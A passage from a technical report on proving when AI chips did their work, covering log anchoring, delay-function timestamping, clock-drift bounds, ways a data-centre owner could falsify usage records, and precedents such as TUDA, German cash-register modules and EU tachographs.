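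Beacon pulses have to travel into the site, against the direction of the outbound link. A second one-way link could bring them in, but two links in opposite directions amount to an ordinary connection, which an isolated site is meant to avoid. A courier could carry the pulses in instead. The bound on a record's earliest possible time would then be as old as the courier's last delivery, while the outbound link would still provide a bound on the latest possible time every hour.

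The owner of a secret site will also want to know what the anchors reveal. According to Mih, a checkpoint reveals only the log's size and how often the owner sends checkpoints. If chips wrote more entries when they were busy, even this could indicate how heavily they were being used. Writing entries on a fixed schedule and padding the log with empty ones would hide this. A root alone reveals nothing about individual chips, although the length of a proof shows roughly how many there could be.

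Proofs leak slightly more, because the proof for chip 0417 includes its neighbour's log head. A verifier could try to guess the neighbour's entry by hashing likely contents until one matched. Cankaya and colleagues found this to be a real danger for their gateway, because if each hash covered a single token (a word or part of a word) from a language model, the verifier could look it up in a table of about 200,000 values. Mixing a secret random value into each log head before it enters the tree prevents such guessing for a usage log.

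An insider could also use the outbound link to leak secrets, because a root looks like random data and 32 bytes of stolen data could replace it. This would leak at most 256 bits an hour, and the next audit would expose it because the owner could not produce log heads that match the false root.

### Proving age without any outside contact

A site that loses all contact, for example on a ship or during a war, cannot get tokens. It can still prove a date if its procedure includes a step that takes a known amount of time and that nobody can skip. Without such a step, a cheat could later do everything an honest owner would have done and write earlier dates into the result.

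A verifiable delay function is a calculation that must be done one step at a time. One version repeatedly squares a number, each time keeping only the remainder after dividing by a huge number whose factors nobody knows. Each squaring needs the result of the one before, so a thousand processors are no faster than one. The final result comes with a short proof that anyone can check quickly.

Landerreche, Stevens and Schaffner (2020), in *Non-interactive Cryptographic Timestamping based on Verifiable Delay Functions*, use such functions to prove the age of a record. Applied to a usage log, the method would work as follows:

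1. The site hashes its current log head and starts squaring from the result.
2. After an hour, it stops and saves the output and its proof.
3. It hashes the output together with the new log head, and starts again from there.
4. When contact resumes, it hands over the whole sequence.

The verifier adds up the squarings since a given entry and divides by the normal speed to get the entry's age. It then subtracts that age from the current time to get the latest time the entry could have been made.

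The weak point is the speed. Let α be the factor by which the owner's hardware is faster than the verifier assumes. For a forged record, Landerreche and colleagues prove that

claimed age ≤ α × min(time since the attacker took over, true age).

An owner who intended to cheat from the start has been in control all along, so the limit is α times the true age.

In the permit example, suppose the site has no contact until 1 July, when the run of 10 June is 21 days old. With hardware twice as fast as the verifier assumes, the owner can do 42 days' worth of squaring in that time and backdate the run to 20 May. With hardware only 30% faster, the owner can backdate it only to 3 June, which is still after the permit rule took effect. To backdate the run to before 1 June, the owner needs hardware at least 43% faster than the verifier assumes.

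Landerreche and colleagues assume that α is no more than 2, but they acknowledge that they cannot guarantee this physically. A cautious verifier who accepted their figure would halve every claimed age. That protects against fast hardware but can leave honest owners unable to prove that a run was legal. Suppose that, during the network failure from 30 May to 3 June, an owner finishes a legal run at noon on 31 May and regains contact at noon on 3 June. The proof shows an age of three days. Halving that age puts the latest bound at midnight at the start of 2 June, which is too late to show that the run was legal. If the verifier could be sure that nobody's hardware was more than 10% faster, the latest bound would be about 18:30 on 31 May, and the run would count as legal.

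The other term in the formula would help if the calculation ran inside a sealed chip. An owner who broke the seal on 10 June could not build on the squarings the chip had already done, and could forge ages only up to α times the number of days since the break. This improves on an earlier scheme, in which an attacker could stretch the age of any existing record.

The site has to keep the calculation running, because each day without power takes a day off the proven age of every earlier entry. Delay functions also don't prevent forward-dating, as Landerreche and colleagues note, because an owner can claim less age than the proof allows. They don't stop equivocation either, since an owner who wants ten versions of a log needs only ten processors. Osadnik, Kaviani and colleagues (2025) report in *Papercraft* that quantum algorithms break every practical delay function known until then, and they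 built a replacement based on a different kind of mathematics.

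## How precisely can these methods together date a chip's work, and what can an owner still get away with?

Delay functions are a last resort for a site with no outside contact. A data centre with a working connection can combine less demanding methods. Pulses and anchors tie the log to outside time, and the chip's own counter measures the time between them.

### The combined design

Suppose chip 0417 now writes an entry every ten minutes, and its data centre anchors the log every hour:

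1. Every ten minutes, the chip receives the latest beacon pulse, reads its meters and its clock's counter, and signs these values together with the hash of the previous entry.
2. On the hour, the data centre puts every chip's log head into a Merkle tree and sends the root to three timestamping authorities and a group of witnesses.
3. The chip receives the tokens and includes their hashes in its next entry, along with the counter reading when they arrived.

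Even if the counter is useless, each entry must have been made after its pulse and before the next anchor. An entry with a pulse from 14:29:57, for example, must have been made between then and the 15:00 anchor. If the owner holds back the pulses, the tokens from 14:00 still set an earliest time, so the dating interval is never much longer than an hour, and a working counter makes it far shorter.

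### Counting from both anchors

Let f be the counter's nominal rate in ticks per second, and ρ its drift bound. If the counter advances by n ticks, then between n ÷ (f(1 + ρ)) and n ÷ (f(1 − ρ)) seconds of real time have passed.

Suppose there are exact anchors at 14:00 and 15:00, and ρ is 1%. According to the counter, the chip wrote an entry 1,800 seconds after the first anchor and 1,800 seconds before the second. The verifier can date the entry from either side:

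- Counting forward from 14:00 gives a time between 14:29:42.2 and 14:30:18.2.
- Counting back from 15:00 gives a time between 14:29:41.8 and 14:30:17.8.

Both must hold, so the chip wrote the entry between 14:29:42.2 and 14:30:17.8, or within about 18 seconds of 14:30. The entry's own pulse may move the earliest possible time to 14:29:57.

Counting from both anchors helps more when an entry is close to one of them. For an entry at 14:50, counting forward leaves an error of up to 30 seconds, but counting back leaves an error of only up to 6 seconds. The uncertainty is roughly ρ times the time to the nearest anchor, so it is greatest halfway between two anchors.

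| Time between anchors | Error at the midpoint, 1% drift | Error at the midpoint, 20 ppm drift |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 18 seconds | 0.04 seconds |
| 6 hours | 1.8 minutes | 0.2 seconds |
| 1 day | 7.1 minutes | 0.9 seconds |
| 1 week | 50 minutes | 6 seconds |

Real anchors are inexact. The authority signs at some point after the chip finishes its log head and before the token arrives, and the token's time T is accurate only to within A. If the counter reads L when the log head is finished and R when the token arrives, the true time was at most T + A at reading L and at least T − A at reading R.

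For an entry with counter reading c, written between anchors 1 and 2, the earliest bound is the later of

- T₁ − A₁ + (c − R₁) ÷ f(1 + ρ)
- T₂ − A₂ − (R₂ − c) ÷ f(1 − ρ)

and the latest bound is the earlier of

- T₁ + A₁ + (c − L₁) ÷ f(1 − ρ)
- T₂ + A₂ − (L₂ − c) ÷ f(1 + ρ).

If tokens take two seconds to arrive and are accurate to one second, the error at the midpoint grows from 18 seconds to about 20. A 20 ppm quartz clock would reduce that error to about two seconds, nearly all of it from the tokens' delay and inaccuracy.

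### Testing for a slowed or stopped clock

These figures are valid only if the clock stayed within its drift bound, which the verifier can partly check. The shortest true time between two anchors is

D = (T₂ − A₂) − (T₁ + A₁).

A properly working counter must advance by at least f(1 − ρ)D ticks between readings L₁ and R₂. If it advances by less, somebody slowed or stopped the clock, or it broke. With exact anchors an hour apart and a drift bound of 1%, the counter must record at least 3,564 seconds. A similar test catches a fast clock, which would record more than 3,636 seconds. The rules should also limit how long a token may take to arrive, because a long wait between L and R makes both tests more lenient.

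If a clock naturally runs 1% fast, the owner could stop it for 71 seconds in every hour and it would stay within the tolerance. That would make little difference to the dates, but if stopping the clock also stopped the meters, the owner could hide about 2% of the chip's work.

A worse weakness is that the test checks only the counter's total advance. Suppose an owner runs the clock at half speed from 14:00 to 14:30 and at one and a half times normal speed until 15:00. The counter advances by exactly an hour, but at 14:40 it reads 14:30. The owner would also have to withhold the pulses from between 14:30 and 14:40, since an entry made at 14:40 would otherwise contain a pulse from about that time.

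The 18-second figure applies to an owner at level 1, who controls the software and the network but cannot tamper with the oscillator. Against an owner who can vary the clock's speed at will, the verifier can rely only on the pulses and anchors. That owner can move an entry by up to an hour, but the error cannot build up from one hour to the next.

### Five attempts to cheat

**A clock slowed by 10%** counts only 3,240 seconds in an hour, so it fails the test at the next anchor. The two estimates also contradict each other. For an entry halfway through the count, counting forward from the earlier anchor gives a time before 14:27:17, and counting back from the later one gives a time after 14:32:43. The verifier can ignore the counter and date the entry to the hour between the anchors. Without anchors, the same clock would have fallen 21 days behind in 210 days.

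If an owner falsely claims that a chip was powered off for six hours, the records look the same as they would after an honest power cut. The chip's place in the tree stays empty for six hours while the rest of the data centre reports as usual. The chip's next entry shows one more restart and, if the clock has no battery, a counter that has barely moved.

If the owner stopped only the clock and kept the chip working, the meters would show hours of work in almost no recorded time. An owner who can also stop the meters, for example by controlling the firmware, can do up to six hours of unrecorded work on each chip without anything in the log revealing it.

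Electricity use might reveal work that an owner leaves out of the records. Ansari notes that data centres already meter their power, which gives a rough measure of computing activity, although no published study has measured how often this method raises false alarms. At 700 watts each, 10,000 H100s would use 42 megawatt-hours in six hours. That should be obvious if the owner claims the whole site was off, but the power used by a few dozen chips could be too small to distinguish from ordinary variation.

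A power cut also gives the owner a chance to restore the chip's memory to an earlier state. Petrie considers this attack on chips that record their used licences, and suggests recording each licence by permanently changing bits in the chip's fuses. However, a chip might have only tens or hundreds of spare bits, which would soon run out if every restart used one. Hourly anchoring is another defence, because a chip restored to an earlier state would write a second entry with a number that an anchored log already contains.

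During a six-hour network outage, the chip keeps writing entries, but they contain no new pulses and nobody anchors them. When the connection returns, the counter must have advanced by at least 21,384 seconds. If it has, and nobody could have tampered with the clock, the verifier can still date every entry to within two minutes.

This also helps the honest owner whose network failed from 30 May to 3 June. Suppose the last anchor was at noon on 30 May and the counter shows that a training run finished 24 hours later. If the clock drifts by at most 1%, the run must have finished by 12:15 on 31 May, before the permit rule took effect. An owner who could vary the clock's speed could produce the same record for a run that finished on 2 June. The verifier should therefore accept the counter's dates during an outage only if the clock is sealed against tampering.

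Suppose the log starts at noon on 1 May and the owner extracts the signing key 30 days later, at noon on 31 May. The owner can then rewrite the entry for noon on 20 May and re-sign every later entry in seconds.

If nobody anchored the log, the old and new versions are equally convincing. A verifier who learns that the owner has the key must discard all 30 days of entries, because any of them could be forged.

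If the owner anchored the log hourly, outside parties have dated 264 roots since noon on 20 May, and each root contains a log head that depends on the original entry. The new version produces different log heads, so the owner can rewrite only the entries made since the last anchor, which cover less than an hour.

Anchoring can't verify the contents of later entries. From 31 May, the owner can record a busy chip as idle and have each false entry anchored on time. If the owner might have had the key since 10 May, the entries from then on still have reliable dates, but their contents may be false.

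One of the three timestamping authorities could collude with the owner and, on 10 June, sign a new log head with the time 20 May. The other two would give the true time. If the rules require all three tokens and use the middle time, the false token can shift the date by only a few seconds.

The counter provides some protection even with a single authority. Suppose the authority signs an honest token at 23:00 on 31 May, then signs another at 00:40 on 1 June that falsely gives the time as midnight. The times on the tokens are an hour apart, but the counter has recorded 100 minutes. To hide the difference, the owner would have to slow the clock as well as bribe the authority.

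| Case | What the verifier sees | What the owner gains |
|---|---|---|
| Clock slowed by 10% | Too few ticks at the next anchor | Can move an entry within one hour |
| Six hours claimed as powered off | Empty places in the tree and one more restart | Nothing if the meters work; otherwise up to six hours of hidden work per chip |
| Six-hour network outage | No anchors, then a counter that passes the test | Less than two minutes with a sealed clock; otherwise up to six hours |
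| Key stolen after 30 days | Nothing unusual | Can falsify later entries and rewrite less than an hour of earlier ones |
| One of three authorities colludes | One token that contradicts the other two | A few seconds at most |

### How much precision does a rule need?

Dates hardly matter for a limit on the total size of a training run, because the verifier only has to add up the operations. They matter when a rule covers work done in a certain month or after a certain day. A dating error of an hour can then put at most an hour's work in the wrong period.

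An H100 can do about 10¹⁵ operations a second in the 16-bit arithmetic common in training. Large training runs typically achieve around 40% of a chip's maximum speed. In an hour, 10,000 such chips therefore do

10,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 3,600 ≈ 1.4 × 10²² operations,

or 0.14% of the EU's threshold of 10²⁵. Nvidia's later B200 is more than twice as fast, which raises the share to about 0.3%. An error of 18 seconds would misplace 0.0007% of the threshold with H100s. Errors in the meters are likely to matter more than that.

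The largest developers have much more computing power. O'Gara and colleagues give more than 100,000 H100s as a typical number for training a leading model. That many chips could do about 10²⁰ operations a second at full speed. According to Ansari, a US executive order revoked in January 2025 used this speed as one of its thresholds for requiring cloud companies to report large clusters. An hour's error is no longer negligible for a cluster of this size, which at 40% utilisation would do 1.4% of the EU threshold in an hour and pass it in less than three days.

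Dating will probably need to become more precise. Ansari reports that the computation used to train leading models has doubled about every six months. If a data centre's speed grew at that rate, the work it does in an hour would rise from 0.14% to 9% of a fixed threshold in three years.

An owner might hide 2% of the work by stopping both clock and meters, and how much work that amounts to also depends on scale. At that rate, 10,000 H100s would need four years to do 10²⁵ hidden operations, but 100,000 would need only five months. A 20 ppm quartz clock would reduce the time an owner could stop the clock undetected from 71 seconds an hour to about four. Comparing anchors a week apart would reduce it further, because missing ticks add up over the week and the anchors' errors do not.

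If a rule starts on 1 June, an anchor at midnight leaves only the ten minutes of work around midnight in doubt, no matter how inaccurate the clock is.

Enforcing a limit on how many chips may work together requires more precise times. If the verifier knew only the hour, 100,000 chips working together for 30 minutes would look the same as two groups of 50,000 working one after the other. With times accurate to 18 seconds, the verifier could tell the two cases apart.

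German rules for smart electricity meters allow the clock in a meter's communication unit to differ from legal time by at most 3% of the shortest billing period. That period is five minutes, so the limit is nine seconds. For an hour-long period, the limit would be 108 seconds. Even a chip whose clock runs up to 1% fast or slow could meet that with hourly anchors, if nobody tampered with it.

### Time-Based Uni-Directional Attestation

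The closest published design is Time-Based Uni-Directional Attestation (TUDA), which lets a computer prove what software it was running at a given time. Fuchs, Birkholz and colleagues (2022), in *Time-Based Uni-Directional Attestation*, use the clock in a TPM and tie it to a timestamping authority:

1. The TPM signs its current tick count, called "left".
2. The computer sends a hash of that signed reading to the authority and gets a timestamp token back.
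3. The TPM signs its tick count again, together with a hash of the token. This reading is called "right".

The authority must have signed the token between the two readings. Suppose the readings were 100 and 102 seconds after the TPM started, and the token's time is 14:00:00. If the TPM signs a statement at 1,900 seconds, TUDA dates the statement between 14:29:58 and 14:30:00.

That two-second interval is too narrow for a clock with 1% drift, which could be 18 seconds off by then. TUDA's formula counts forward from one token and has no term for drift. Fuchs and colleagues instead treat drift as a reason to get a new token. The combined design also counts back from the next token, which would reveal a clock that had drifted too far.

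TUDA has several features that would suit AI chips. The verifier does not have to send anything, so the statements can leave an isolated site over a one-way link. At each restart, the TPM generates a new random number to identify that session, so the owner cannot pass off tick counts from before a power cut as later ones. The TPM can also create signing keys that stop working if the computer's software changes. A chip with such a key could sign entries only while running the approved metering software.

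Fuchs and colleagues call the protection against later key theft "forward authenticity". It requires the computer to record its evidence much sooner than anyone could be expected to steal the key. They consider about one update a minute enough for an audit log. When verifiers request statements on demand, the researchers suggest a minimum interval of ten seconds, which leaves about 80% of the TPM's capacity for other work.

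TUDA also relies on the TPM more than a chip verifier should. Fuchs and colleagues assume that the hardware will detect attacks on its clock, but the TPM's settings let its owner change the clock's rate by up to 32.5%. The draft expired in January 2023 with its section on security considerations still marked "TBD".

A newer draft, *Hardware Attestation of Time (HAT)* (Condrey, 2026), assumes that the computer's operator is the adversary. The TPM signs its clock reading before and after a computation to prove that the computation took at least a certain amount of time. The verifier rejects the proof if the TPM restarted in between or if its clock was flagged as unreliable at the start. Without an outside authority, HAT can prove this minimum duration but not the date of the work.

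Condrey recommends a tolerance of 5–10% when checking durations, to allow for clock drift. Condrey's draft covers voltage attacks, resets and software imitations of a TPM, but not the command that adjusts the clock's rate. An owner who sped up the clock by 32.5% could make a 45-minute computation appear to have taken an hour. Anchors before and after the computation would expose this.

### Cash registers and tachographs

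Governments already require people to keep records on their own devices, even when those people have reason to falsify the records. In Germany, electronic cash registers need a certified security module to protect sales records. BSI, the country's information security agency, standardises the format of the protected records and the interface for exporting them, so an inspector should not need different software for each manufacturer's modules.

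The official tests for these modules cover updating their internal time. That function needs as much protection as the clock itself, because a shopkeeper who could set the time might move sales into another tax year. In 2021, BSI published rules for temporarily keeping a module's certification valid in justified exceptional cases. AI chips would need similar rules, because honest owners would have no valid way to keep records if a regulator found a flaw in a clock and immediately withdrew its approval.

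The tachographs in EU lorries are a closer precedent. They record when drivers work and rest, and the haulage companies that own them may want to hide illegally long hours. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2016/799 Annex IC* (2016), in its original version, set detailed rules for their clocks:

- The clock may drift by at most two seconds a day under test conditions, which is 23 ppm.
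- A cut in the external power supply must not affect the clock unless it lasts 12 months or more.
- The tachograph records interruptions to its power supply that last longer than 200 milliseconds.
- If the clock differs from satellite time by more than a minute, the tachograph records a "time conflict" with the clock's reading, then corrects the clock.
- If a driver inserts a card that was last removed at a time later than the tachograph's current time, it records a "time overlap".

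The last rule compares the clocks of different lorries, since drivers carry their cards from one lorry to another. If one lorry's clock is slow, a card used in another lorry can reveal the error.

Setting an AI chip's clock from satellite time, as the tachograph does, would be risky because an owner could replay old signals and make the device change a correct clock to a false time. The record of the clock's earlier reading would help an inspector reconstruct what happened. But after recording one time conflict, the tachograph records no further conflicts for 12 hours.

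The tachograph also records no time conflict if it has received no valid satellite signal for 30 days or more. This exception probably exists because a clock that drifts two seconds a day could be a minute off after 30 days even if nobody has touched it. Under a separate rule, the tachograph records an event after three hours of driving without a satellite position, which makes it harder to block the signals on purpose. An AI chip sits still in a building, so its rules would have to treat a long period without a signal as suspicious in itself.

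Both checks, and the one for power interruptions, are off while a workshop calibrates the tachograph. AI chips would have the same weakness if repair technicians could reset a chip's clock without leaving a record. A safer design would log every adjustment and anchor the log before and after each one.

The European Commission's *TRACE II Tachograph Enforcement Guidance* (2023) distinguishes two versions of the "smart" tachographs that use satellite signals. Galileo's authentication service, OSNMA, was not ready in time for version 2. Logistics UK's *Smart Tachograph 2* explains that manufacturers therefore introduced "transitional" devices. A chip regulator could avoid that problem by having the outside time services running before requiring chips to use them.
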